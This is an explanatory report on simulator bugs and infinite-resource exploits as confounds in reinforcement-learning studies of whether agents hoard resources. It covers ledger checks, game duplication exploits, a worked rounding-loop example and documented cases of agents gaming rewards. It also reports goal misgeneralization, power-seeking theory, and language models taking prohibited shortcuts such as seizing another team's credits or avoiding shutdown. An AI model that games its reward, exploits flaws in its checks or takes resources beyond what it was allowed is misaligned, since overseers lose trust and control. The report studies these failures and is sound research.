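# Simulator exploits and infinite-resource bugs as confounds in economic reinforcement-learning experiments

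## Simulated economies, learned accumulation and the problem of faults

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a score for each result and, over many attempts, learns to act in ways that score higher. Economists and computer scientists have used the method to train agents that work, trade and save in simulated economies. AI safety researchers also ask whether training for long-run success makes an agent pile up resources whether or not its task calls for them, and a simulated economy looks like a good place to study this. A researcher could train agents, run them in the economy and count what they own at the end.

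The count of an agent's final holdings can mislead, because the economy is software and may contain errors. If a mistake in the market code lets an agent sell the same log twice, an agent with no general leaning toward accumulation can still finish with a fortune. A fault is a flaw that creates resources the designers did not mean to provide, and an exploit is behaviour that profits from a fault.

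### One agent in one economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studies income tax in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. In its smaller version, four agents move around a 25-by-25 grid. They collect wood and stone, trade both with one another for coins, and use one unit of each material to build a house. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill level.

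The environment, or simulator, is the program that tracks the map, the market and each agent's belongings. At each step it sends the agent an observation, which consists of an 11-by-11 window of the map around the agent, its stock of wood, stone and coins, its skill, the state of the market and the current tax rates. The agent then takes one of 50 actions. Four are moves, and 44 are market orders to buy or sell wood or stone at one of eleven prices, from 0 to 10 coins. The other two are building a house and doing nothing. The environment then updates the world and returns a reward. After 1,000 steps, which represent ten tax years, the episode ends and a new one begins in which the agents have no coins.

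The reward is where the designers write down what counts as doing well. Zheng and colleagues took theirs from the economic theory of taxation. An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour so far has the utility

u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

and its reward at each step is the change in u since the step before. Because the exponent is below one, every further coin adds a little less than the last. Labour counts against the agent at fixed rates: 0.21 for a move, 0.05 for a trade, 2.1 for building a house.

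The agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, is a neural network that gives each of the 50 actions a probability. Thirty copies of the economy run in parallel. The training program collects the record of each run, called a rollout, and adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable and the others less probable. Zheng and colleagues trained the network for over a billion steps.

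Training aims to maximize the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Zheng and colleagues set γ at 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 82% of its value and one at the end of the episode about 13.5%. If γ were 0.9, a reward 100 steps away would count for practically nothing, and the agent would have little reason to gather wood now for a house it builds much later. When researchers speak of training an agent on long-run outcomes, they usually mean using a discount factor close to 1.

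Without being told how to earn income, agents with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build. High earners also learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between tax years. This is not an exploit in the sense used here, because it creates no new coins. Building a house does create new coins, since the environment credits the builder without charging a buyer, but the designers intended this. Identifying a fault therefore requires knowing which sources of money the designers intended, as well as detecting new money.

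### Gathering more than the task needs

Researchers might train agents in such an economy and then ask whether they gather more than the task needs. In Gather-Trade-Build, a large pile of coins is no evidence either way, because agents are rewarded for coins less labour. The reward also sets a point beyond which building is no longer worthwhile. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins for another house, which by the formula above adds about 7.6 to its utility if it has no coins and about 2.9 if it has 200. Ignoring taxes, the gain no longer makes up for the 2.1 units of labour that building takes once the agent has about 880 coins. Accumulation would need explaining only if an agent kept building past that point, because it would then be losing reward.

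Acquisitiveness here means a policy's tendency to gain and keep more resources than its task needs, across different environments. The last condition matters most, because hoarding in a single economy shows little. An agent that hoards wood on a map where wood always sold well has learned a fact about that map, which may be of no use elsewhere. Stronger evidence of a tendency would be the agent hoarding again in environments where it does not pay.

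There are theoretical reasons to look for such a tendency. Some researchers have expected intelligent agents to seek resources and power, while others have replied that agents need not have any such human-like instinct. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) addressed this dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options open. The theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained network may fall well short of optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to training, but it relies on simplifying assumptions, including that training picks at random from the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received. Neither result predicts how many coins an agent will hold in a particular market, which would have to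 be found by experiment.

A short and incomplete search of preprints up to October 2026 found no published experiment that trains agents in an economy and then tests them for acquisitiveness elsewhere, though one may exist. The closest experiments use small game worlds without prices or trade.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, while a key earned nothing by itself. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was worthwhile. The researchers then put the agent into mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detours could only delay its reward. The agent thus accumulated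 a surplus to its own detriment, even though the environment had no fault and the reward was correct. Now and then it also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which displayed the keys it already had. A learned response to the look of a key would explain this behaviour, but a drive toward wealth would not.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a similar case. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. By then it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes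 was enough to remove the difference. The agent collected surplus shields because in training it had hardly ever seen a world without monsters.

Both groups call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. This shows that training can produce over-collection without any bug in the simulator, which gives the hypothesis of learned acquisitiveness some support. The effect may be narrow, though, since keys and shields are single kinds of object and neither group tested whether the habit spread to other goods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests and shows why any such test needs settings where different goals lead to different behavior. An agent that seeks only chests and one that also seeks keys behave in much the same way in most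 mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but differently in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

Other recent work addresses related questions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents in Crafter, a survival game, that quickly accumulate materials and tools. The agents were trained to maximise empowerment, roughly the degree of control an agent has over its own future. Materials give control, so the objective itself favoured gathering them. *EcoGym* (2026) tests the long-range planning of language-model agents in several simulated economies, so getting rich there may be a sign of skill.

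*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures a tendency rather than an ability. It tested ten existing language models on seven office tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which most versions of the task prohibited; one shortcut was to move cloud credits out of another team's budget without approval. Across all tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The study involved no training and no economy, and its shortcuts include avoiding shutdown as well as taking resources. Ambiguous instructions or learned associations could lead a model to the same action, so the paper uses its label to describe the action, whatever the cause.

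### Confounds, flawed rewards and flawed environments

The same caution applies even more strongly to an agent that has had millions of steps to learn the peculiarities of one simulator. In an experiment on acquisitiveness, a fault in the simulated economy is a confound, a second cause that can produce the measured result and so leaves its explanation uncertain.

A constructed example shows how strong the effect can be. Take the least skilled builder in Gather-Trade-Build again, and suppose that a market error pays a seller 10 coins without removing goods from the seller or money from a buyer. (Nothing suggests that the real program has such an error.) The agent can now earn 10 coins with 0.05 units of labour, where it used to need 2.1 units plus the labour of gathering. By the same formula, earning another 10 coins remains worth the labour until the agent owns about ten billion. Using the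 error at every step of an episode would bring in only 10,000. The reward function and the learning algorithm are unchanged, and only the labour needed to earn a coin is different. An observer who looked only at final wealth could easily mistake the result for a change in the agent.

Econometricians call this difficulty the problem of identification. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. He also notes that reinforcement-learning researchers have an advantage over economists who study real markets, because they own the process that generates their data. They can alter the simulator and rerun it as often as their computing budget allows. But an agent learns only from that simulator, and Rawat lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the limits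 on the method's success.

Exploits are a form of specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the objective as written without doing what its designers intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) include the training environment in the specification along with the reward function, so a simulator bug counts as a mistake in specifying the task. They attribute the underlying problem to a false assumption about how the simulated world works, often one the designer did not realise they were making.

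*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, divides these cases into two types. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the rules of the world but is rewarded for the wrong thing. If an economy rewarded agents for the number of trades they made, for example, two of them could collect reward by passing one log back and forth. In the second, the environment is flawed. The reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets the agent get it without doing what the designers intended, as in the double sale of a log. Designers usually fix the first type by rewriting the reward and the second by repairing the simulator.

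Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments "necessarily fuzzy", because reward and environment jointly define the task. Their best example is from the video game StarCraft II, where agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the environment's boundary logic, so the collection lists the case as an environment flaw. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have been listed under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead deducted reward whenever the built-in AI took over.

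The choice between these remedies can affect the results of a study of accumulation. Researchers who find that their market creates coins could correct the market, or they could leave it alone and stop rewarding the extra coins. The second remedy removes the direct incentive, but agents can still end up with the extra coins, and a measure of wealth would still count them.

In principle, exploiting a simulator fault and being acquisitive affect an agent's reward differently. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that profits from a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on it once circumstances change. An agent that exploits a fault should therefore earn high reward in the economy that has the fault, while an acquisitive agent should lose reward to needless gathering in an economy without faults. One agent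 can also do both, since a policy that spent its training collecting free coins might go on collecting coins where they are no longer free. An agent's final wealth in the economy where it trained is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

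## How a simulated economy yields unlimited resources, and why training finds the fault

Once the designers have decided which sources of coins and goods they intend, they can check for others by bookkeeping. A simulator can count every unit of every resource at every step, so its totals should match a list of the events that create and destroy resources.

### The ledger invariant

Take a single resource such as wood, and let h_i(t) be the amount that holder i has at step t. The holders are the agents plus any other place where the program keeps wood, for instance a market that stores a seller's logs until a buyer accepts the price. The total stock S(t) is the sum of all these holdings. Before the experiment, the designers declare which events produce wood and which consume it. If those events produce P(t) units and consume C(t) units during step t, then

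S(t+1) − S(t) = P(t) − C(t)

This rule is the ledger invariant. In Gather-Trade-Build, the economy that Zheng and colleagues used, gathering should produce wood and building a house should consume one unit of it. If the agents start with no wood, gather 300 units and build 120 houses, they and the market should hold a total of 180 units at the end.

Trade does not appear in the equation because it cancels. Write x_ij for the amount that holder i hands to holder j during the step, and p_i and c_i for what holder i produces and consumes. The change in one holder's stock is

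h_i(t+1) − h_i(t) = p_i − c_i + Σ_j x_ji − Σ_j x_ij

If we add these equations for all holders, every transfer appears twice, with a plus sign for the recipient and a minus sign for the sender, so it cancels out. When one agent sells another three logs, the total number of logs changes by −3 + 3 = 0. The coins that pay for the logs also cancel out, as does a tax that the environment collects and pays out in full.

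If a faulty transfer takes *a* units from the sender and gives *b* units to the recipient, the total stock changes by *b* − *a* although nobody has produced or consumed anything. The program has created goods if this difference is positive and lost them if it is negative. For example, if the same log is sold twice and the program doesn't remove it from the seller the second time, *b* − *a* = 1 for the second sale. Faults with opposite signs can offset each other in the total for an episode, so it is safer to check at every step that the stock changes only through production and consumption.

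### How programs come to create goods

Online games are a useful source of examples because thousands of people trade in them for years and the operators sometimes publish an account of what went wrong. The incidents are not evidence about trained agents, since the players are human and the games are not research simulators. But both kinds of program move goods between accounts, and a research simulator could fail in the same ways. *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stephens and Exton, 2021) mentions bugs in Animal Crossing: New Horizons (2020) that let players generate unlimited money. The paper attributes hyperinflation to the bugs but does not explain how they worked. The mechanism is better known for other games.

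Duplication often happens when the program completes only part of a transfer. If it credits the recipient but stops before debiting the sender, both own the goods. A crash can have the same effect if the program has saved the recipient's new record but then reloads an old copy of the sender's. Jagex, the company behind the online game RuneScape, reported in *A Message Regarding Bug Abuse* (2021) that someone had used a popular player's accounts to crash game worlds in order to duplicate items and wealth and sell them for real money.

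Amazon's online game New World had several faults of this kind in 2021. After Amazon let players move characters between servers, some who had moved could send gold to others without losing any. Sirus Gaming attributed this to characters that persisted on the old server. Another bug duplicated coins and items when players traded, and patch notes in GameBanshee's *New World Update 1.0.5, Dev Blogs* list a fix for duplication through storage sheds and crafting stations. Some of the faults took deliberate effort to find. PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits* quotes Amazon as saying that players discovered one through packet manipulation, which means altering the messages their computers sent to the server.

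A program can also go wrong by accepting a negative quantity. Suppose an agent with no logs orders −3 logs at 5 coins each. The market checks that the agent can afford the price of −15 coins, and the check always succeeds. It then subtracts −15 coins from the agent's purse, which adds 15, and leaves the agent with −3 logs. If the seller gains three logs, the total still balances, so the ledger invariant alone would not detect the fault. The program must also check that no holding falls below zero. If it instead resets a negative stock to zero, it creates three logs and the total no longer balances.

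New World came close to this when Amazon tried to contain the trading bug by switching off all transfers of wealth between players. The change affected the code that charged a company of players for improving its town. According to PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit*, the game added the price of an upgrade to the company's treasury instead of deducting it. The upgrade did not go through, so players could press the button repeatedly. Many did so without meaning to cheat, because they thought the button was not working.

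Rounding is a less obvious source of new money. If a good is worth 1.2 coins and the market deals only in whole coins, every sale has to round the price up or down. The errors might roughly cancel over many mixed trades, but an agent can choose only the trades that round in its favour. Gather-Trade-Build avoids this problem in its market by allowing only whole-number prices.

Respawns and resets put resources back into the world after agents have used them. They cause trouble when the program restores a source too soon and lets the agent keep what it harvested. For example, an agent might cut ten trees in one corner of the map and walk away. The program then deletes that corner from memory to save space, and when the agent returns, rebuilds it from its original description with ten new trees. Even if the designers meant trees to take 500 steps to grow back, the agent can get wood as fast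 as it can cut it by leaving and returning. Every log still comes from cutting a tree, which is a declared source, so the ledger reveals the fault only if it also includes a count of standing trees and a limit on how fast they grow.

In physics simulators, the unlimited resource can be energy. These simulators advance time in small steps, and some simple methods of doing this add energy at each step. For example, suppose a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 has position x and velocity v. The simplest method, with a time step of length d, computes the new position as x + vd and the new velocity as v − xd. The squares of these add up to (1 + d²)(x² + v²), so the energy, (x² + v²)/2, grows by a factor of exactly 1 + d² at every step. With d = 0.1, it grows by 1% a step and doubles in about 70 steps, although no outside force drives the weight. In an economy, this would matter if agents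 could use motion for something they otherwise pay for, such as transport or power.

### The starbase exploit in EVE Online

The best-described of these incidents involved a missing cost in EVE Online, a space game in which groups of players, called corporations, run factories known as starbases. Within a starbase, reactors turn raw materials into more valuable ones and silos store the products. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009), a long account published by the game's developer, CCP, explains the code behind the fault step by step.

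Production ran in one-hour cycles. To save computing time, reactors did not hold any goods. A reactor with enough inputs used them up and set a marker to show it had produced. In the next cycle, the program checked the marker and, if it was set, added the product to the silo. The program processed the structures in order, starting with those that had nothing feeding into them. To save time, CCP's programmers made it skip any reactor among these, because they assumed a reactor without inputs could never run.

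The shortcut failed when a player disconnected the supply to a running reactor. The program then skipped the reactor, so its marker never changed, and every hour the silo received another load of goods made from nothing. The fix was to process every reactor, whether or not anything fed into it.

A ledger that counted every unit arriving in a silo as declared production would have balanced despite the bug. The accounting rule has to tie outputs to inputs. For a recipe that turns one unit of A into one unit of B, the production of B must equal the consumption of A, and the bugged reactors violated this every hour.

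CCP found 203 reactors in the faulty state that were making the most valuable materials. It estimated the profit at about 6.7 trillion ISK, the game's currency, within a range of six to twelve trillion. Three corporations, apparently set up for the purpose, had taken 88% of the 6.7 trillion. That total was only about 0.7% of a year's trade on the game's market. A fault can therefore make a few owners very rich while hardly showing in the figures for the whole economy.

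The fault also went unnoticed for a long time. CCP confirmed in its *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008) that the fault had been exploitable since February 2007, and assumed that it dated back to November 2004, when starbases first appeared. Old copies of the database showed players using it from at least January 2008. CCP learned of it in December 2008 from a player's complaint, which had gone unanswered for five days. Market data had given little warning, because demand for the materials and the quantity traded had both been rising for years. Once CCP knew the cause, it could list the culprits with a single database query for reactors that reported production with nothing feeding into them. CCP destroyed 178 starbases and banned more than 70 accounts.

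Cleaning up afterwards can be just as laborious. GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* (2021) reports that Amazon's first pass through New World removed over 80% of the value of the duplicated coins and items, and a later pass removed 98% of the rest, so less than 0.4% remained. Amazon said the remainder belonged to players who had stumbled on the bug without exploiting it. Amazon could make these corrections because it could trace how much each company of players had gained from the fault. A simulator that records only final holdings would not allow this.

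### Growth that the designers intended

Most game economies constantly create new money, as Gather-Trade-Build does when it pays for a house. Stephens and Exton point out that a game which pays players for killing monsters is "effectively printing money". Designers balance these sources with sinks, such as auction fees, that take money out. Amazon wrote in a developer blog, reproduced in Icy Veins' *Developer Blog on Most Current New World Issues*, that every New World server was creating more gold than it removed. The company considered this healthy and planned to step in if the balance came close to turning negative.

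Even an unlimited supply can be deliberate. Stephens and Exton mention the early online game Ultima Online, where creatures returned at a fixed rate but players hunted them faster, wrecking the game's ecology within moments of its opening. Later games therefore let monsters return without limit and relied on sinks to hold inflation down. Stephens and Exton built a small economy like those of the later games and trained reinforcement-learning agents in it. One group of agents fought monsters for materials such as wood and metal, and the other bought the materials, made swords and sold them back. Monsters were unlimited, and the environment discarded any materials that nobody had ordered, to prevent hyperinflation. Sword prices still rose over the simulation. This is direct evidence from a trading economy with trained agents, and the price growth can be explained without a bug.

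When designers declare which events are meant to create wealth, they also have to state how much each should yield. New World's cows and beehives were meant to yield milk and honey, but they yielded more than Amazon had estimated, so it cut milk by 65% and honey from apiaries by 50%. Checking production against a ledger that listed cows as a source but gave no rate would not have revealed the excess.

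Some cases are hard to classify. Engadget describes a group of EVE Online players who earned loyalty points, a second currency, by having ships destroyed. A bug paid them for surviving cargo as well as lost cargo, and they could reuse what survived, so they began blowing up their own freighters. After CCP fixed this, the group drove up the market price of an item that hardly anyone bought. Once the game's price index reflected the higher price, they destroyed ships full of the item and collected billions of points at almost no cost. They made a profit of over five trillion ISK. The payouts in this later scheme followed the game's own valuation rules, and CCP had not yet decided whether to call it an exploit when Engadget reported it. Researchers who want to measure accumulation would do well to define in writing what counts as an exploit before training, because afterwards they may be tempted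 to call any surprising fortune a bug.

### A sawmill that pays too much

The following constructed example traces a fault from the price list to the trained policy. In an economy with a sawmill, a log costs 5 coins and makes 4 planks, which sell for 1.2 coins each. The planks from one log therefore sell for 4.8 coins, or 96% of the log's cost. The designers intended this small loss because planks are for building houses.

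The market, however, rounds the total of each order up to a whole coin. An order for four planks comes to 4.8 coins and pays 5, so the agent breaks even. If the agent sells the planks in four separate orders, each order comes to 1.2 coins and pays 2, for a total of 8 coins. Buying a log, turning it into planks and selling them one at a time therefore returns 8/5 = 1.6 times the coins spent.

A conversion loop is a series of trades or crafting steps that ends with the good it started from. It is a fault if it returns more than the agent put in and the designers did not intend the gain. If the agent reinvests what it gets back, the gain grows exponentially. An agent that starts with 100 coins and spends everything on logs each trip has about 100 × 1.6^10, or 11,000, coins after ten trips. At the intended prices, it would have about 66.

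This assumes that the market always has coins to pay with and that the price of logs stays at 5. If the buyer of the planks were another agent with limited money, each sale would only transfer coins between agents, and the loop would stop when the buyer ran out. If every purchase raised the price of the next log, the profit would shrink to zero once a log cost 8 coins. Unlimited gains require a trading partner that never runs out of money and a price that does not respond to trades, and simple shops in simulators often have both.

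The ledger reveals the sawmill loop only if its entries record what the designers intended. If they declared that the shop creates 1.2 coins for each plank it buys, the coin total exceeds the declared amount by 3.2 coins per log. If someone instead copied the amounts from the program, including its rounding, the totals match and the loop goes unnoticed.

### Why training settles on the loop

Suppose that the agent's reward is simply the change in its coins. To keep the sums short, let it trade only one log at a time, without reinvesting. It buys a log (−5 coins), mills it (0) and places the four separate orders as a single action (+8). One trip is worth −5 + 8γ² at the moment it begins, because the sale comes two steps after the purchase. The next trip starts three steps later and counts for γ³ times as much, the one after that for γ⁶ times as much, and so on. Adding up this series gives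 the value of running the loop forever:

(8γ² − 5) / (1 − γ³)

The honest alternative is to build houses. Say that the whole routine of gathering and building takes 20 steps and pays 15 coins on the last of them. Its value is

15γ^19 / (1 − γ^20)

The table compares the two for several discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Sawmill loop | Building houses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
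| 0.9 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 68 |
| 0.998 | 496 | 368 |

The loop becomes more valuable than building when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.799. By a common rule of thumb, an agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or five steps at γ = 0.8, so it can favor the loop without valuing the distant future. An agent with a shorter horizon would leave the fault alone because it discounts too heavily the 8 coins it receives two steps after paying 5 for the log. An agent with a longer horizon does better with the loop, which earns an average of one coin per step, compared with three quarters of a coin for building.

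Reinvestment makes the incentive far stronger. Each trip multiplies the stake by 1.6 but takes three steps, which discount it by a factor of γ³. When γ is above about 0.855, the product 1.6γ³ is greater than one, so a longer run of reinvestment is always worth more than a shorter one. At γ = 0.9, each extra trip raises the discounted value of the final sum by about 17%. If the episode is long enough, reinvestment is worth more than any fixed income from houses.

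Training can reinforce a profitable loop only after the agent has experienced it. An agent that chooses at random among ten actions picks the right three in the right order about once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 attempts. If an attempt can begin at any step, the agent completes the loop about 1,000 times in a million steps, provided it has the 5 coins it needs each time. Longer routines are much harder to find by chance. If building a house took eight particular actions in a row, an agent acting at random for a million steps would have about a 1% chance of doing it even once.

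The numbers are similar for an economy of realistic size. Gather-Trade-Build has 50 actions, so a given sequence of three comes up once in 125,000 random tries. Zheng and colleagues trained their network for a billion or more steps, and random play alone would produce the sequence about 8,000 times in that many steps.

Training then makes the sequence more common, and each completion further reinforces its three actions. If the probability of each action rises from 10% to 20%, the whole sequence becomes eight times as frequent. At 50% each, the agent completes it in one attempt out of eight.

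Agents tend to learn the loop backwards. Selling planks one by one brings an immediate reward, so an agent that happens to have planks learns this step first. Planks then become valuable, which makes it worthwhile to mill a log, and in turn to buy one. This process can fail because an agent early in training seldom does the right thing with a log it has bought. Buying a log then usually just loses 5 coins, and the agent may stop doing it before it has learned the other steps. Some training runs may therefore never exploit the fault. Starting the agents with a few planks, or letting them find some on the map, would make the fault much easier to discover.

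The agent does not need to know that the price is a mistake, because a coin from the sawmill earns the same reward as a coin from a house. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes reinforcement learning as an optimizer that has access only to its world and its tools for changing it, so odd features of a simulator can lead to powerful behaviour. Dharna and colleagues likewise consider models trained this way exceptionally prone to breaking the limits their developers set. Even people can set off a fault by accident, as the New World players did when they kept pressing the upgrade button. Unlike those players, an agent rewarded for each press has a reason to continue and no threat of a ban to deter it.

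### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Because random play rarely completes a long routine, designers often add small rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, a term from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, and then for picking them up.

Reward shaping can create an exploitable loop even in a simulator with no fault. Suppose the designers of an economy want agents to gather wood for houses, so they add one point of reward each time an agent picks up a log. If dropping a log carries no penalty, an agent can pick up and drop the same log forever, and its reward keeps growing even though the stock of wood does not change and the ledger balances.

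Something similar happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 report that they rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it rode towards the goal and losing none when it rode back.

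Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point every two steps. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough earns more than the goal is worth. The obvious fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back. Each round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

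Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this repair works in general. Their method assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the world, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever the rules of the environment. The proof is short. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set it out by adding up the bonuses along a path. For three steps, with each bonus discounted as usual, the sum is

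(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + (γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel, as transfers do in the ledger, so the sum over a path of T steps is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below one and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer. The sum then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

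Without discounting, the bonuses along a path that returns to its starting state add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. With discounting, a single circuit may leave a small remainder, but the bonuses over an endless series of circuits still add up to −Φ(s₀), the same as over any other endless path. In the log example, if the potential is the number of logs the agent holds, picking one up with empty hands earns γ × 1 − 0 = γ. Dropping it on the next step earns γ × 0 − 1 = −1, which discounting turns into −γ, so the two bonuses cancel.

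Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other kind of added reward is safe in every possible environment. Jenner and colleagues show that this limit often remains even when the designer knows that some moves are impossible. Only potential-based bonuses are sure to be safe as long as the remaining possibilities include environments in which the agent can choose between possible next states.

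In episodes of limited length, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) does not disappear. In Gather-Trade-Build it would keep about 13.5% of its weight, like any other reward at the end of an episode. A designer who used an agent's coins as the potential, to encourage earning, would in effect reward it with 0.135 points for each coin it still held at the end. That would be a serious mistake in a study of acquisitiveness, because the bonus directly rewards hoarding. Setting the potential to zero in the final state removes the term.

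The theorem protects against loops in the reward, but not against loops that create goods. Each trip through the sawmill leaves the agent with three more coins, so it does not return to the state where it began. If running the mill forever was the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after any potential-based bonus is added, so this kind of shaping can neither cause the exploit nor remove it.

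Prices can, however, satisfy a similar condition. Suppose each good can be assigned a value, with a coin worth 1, so that no purchase, sale or recipe gives an agent more value than it takes. Then no loop can return more of the starting good than went into it, because no step adds value. At the intended prices, the sawmill's goods can be given such values, with a plank worth 1.2 and a log worth anything from 4.8 to 5. The rounding error makes this impossible, because a plank that sells for 2 coins must be worth at least 2, so a log that makes four planks must be worth at least 8, but the shop sells logs for 5, so a log can be worth at most 5. Algorithms that search a price list for loops look for contradictions like this one, and they don't need a trained agent.

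## Documented exploits by trained and evolved agents

Trained agents and programs evolved by artificial selection have exploited faults similar to those in the constructed sawmill example and in New World, where human players duplicated gold. Most of the documented cases come from video games and physics simulators, not trading economies. Some faults gave the agent something it could use, such as energy or a key, while others gave it only points.

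### Free energy in simulated bodies

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms run a population of candidate designs, score each one with a fitness function and copy the high scorers with small random changes. If a change happens to exploit a fault, the design scores higher and leaves more copies, even if it learns nothing while it runs.

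In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures moved unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator advanced time using Euler's method, a simple procedure whose errors built up when parts moved fast.

The weight on a spring in the previous section, which was also simulated with Euler's method, shows why fast movement matters. For stiffness k and mass m, the energy grows by a factor of 1 + (k/m)d² at each time step of length d. With d = 0.1, the original weight gains 1% more energy at each step, but a weight one hundred times lighter doubles its energy. This kind of error is largest in quick back-and-forth motion, which a creature's small, light parts can produce even though its limbs are not springs.

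Sims found a separate fault when he selected creatures for jumping. Some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built from cells. Their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. This shortcut was meant to save computing time, like the skipped reactors in EVE Online. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. The push supplied free energy, which the robots used to vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping at ground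 contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

A fault can also remove a penalty. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher for putting less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made the simulator suspect. The software was braking so hard that the number for the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored a violent stop as a gentle one.

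Agents can sometimes gain energy in surprising ways even when the simulator's physics is correct. Sims tried to evolve walking creatures by scoring their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, then fell over. The energy came from their starting height, which they gained without expending any energy. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. The equivalent in an economy would be an agent that could choose its own starting wealth.

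In all these simulators the energy went straight into movement, and no creature could save it up. An often-repeated story about PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulator by Larry Yaeger, involves energy that creatures needed to survive. In the usual retelling, parents used no energy in giving birth and could eat their offspring, so they could gain energy by reproducing. A record of total energy would have shown an increase at every birth. The retelling includes no figures and omits how Yaeger noticed or corrected the fault, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence that the exploit happened.

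### Keys, treasure and phantom tools

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores chambers, avoids traps, and collects treasure and keys. Keys open doors, so they are a resource that an agent can hold and use up.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one human game that scored 71,500 points. They trained an agent from a starting point near the end of that recording, and moved the starting point further back whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from there on. Because only the score had to match, the agent could play differently from the human. It eventually scored 74,500. A video of its play shows a key reappearing after enough time has passed, which let the agent take a different route from the demonstration.

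Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", and they did not patch it. They attribute the higher score to extra diamonds. Whether this was an exploit depends on whose intentions count. The researchers had not expected a second key, but the game's programmers may have meant the key to return. The same question arises whenever researchers use a commercial game as their environment.

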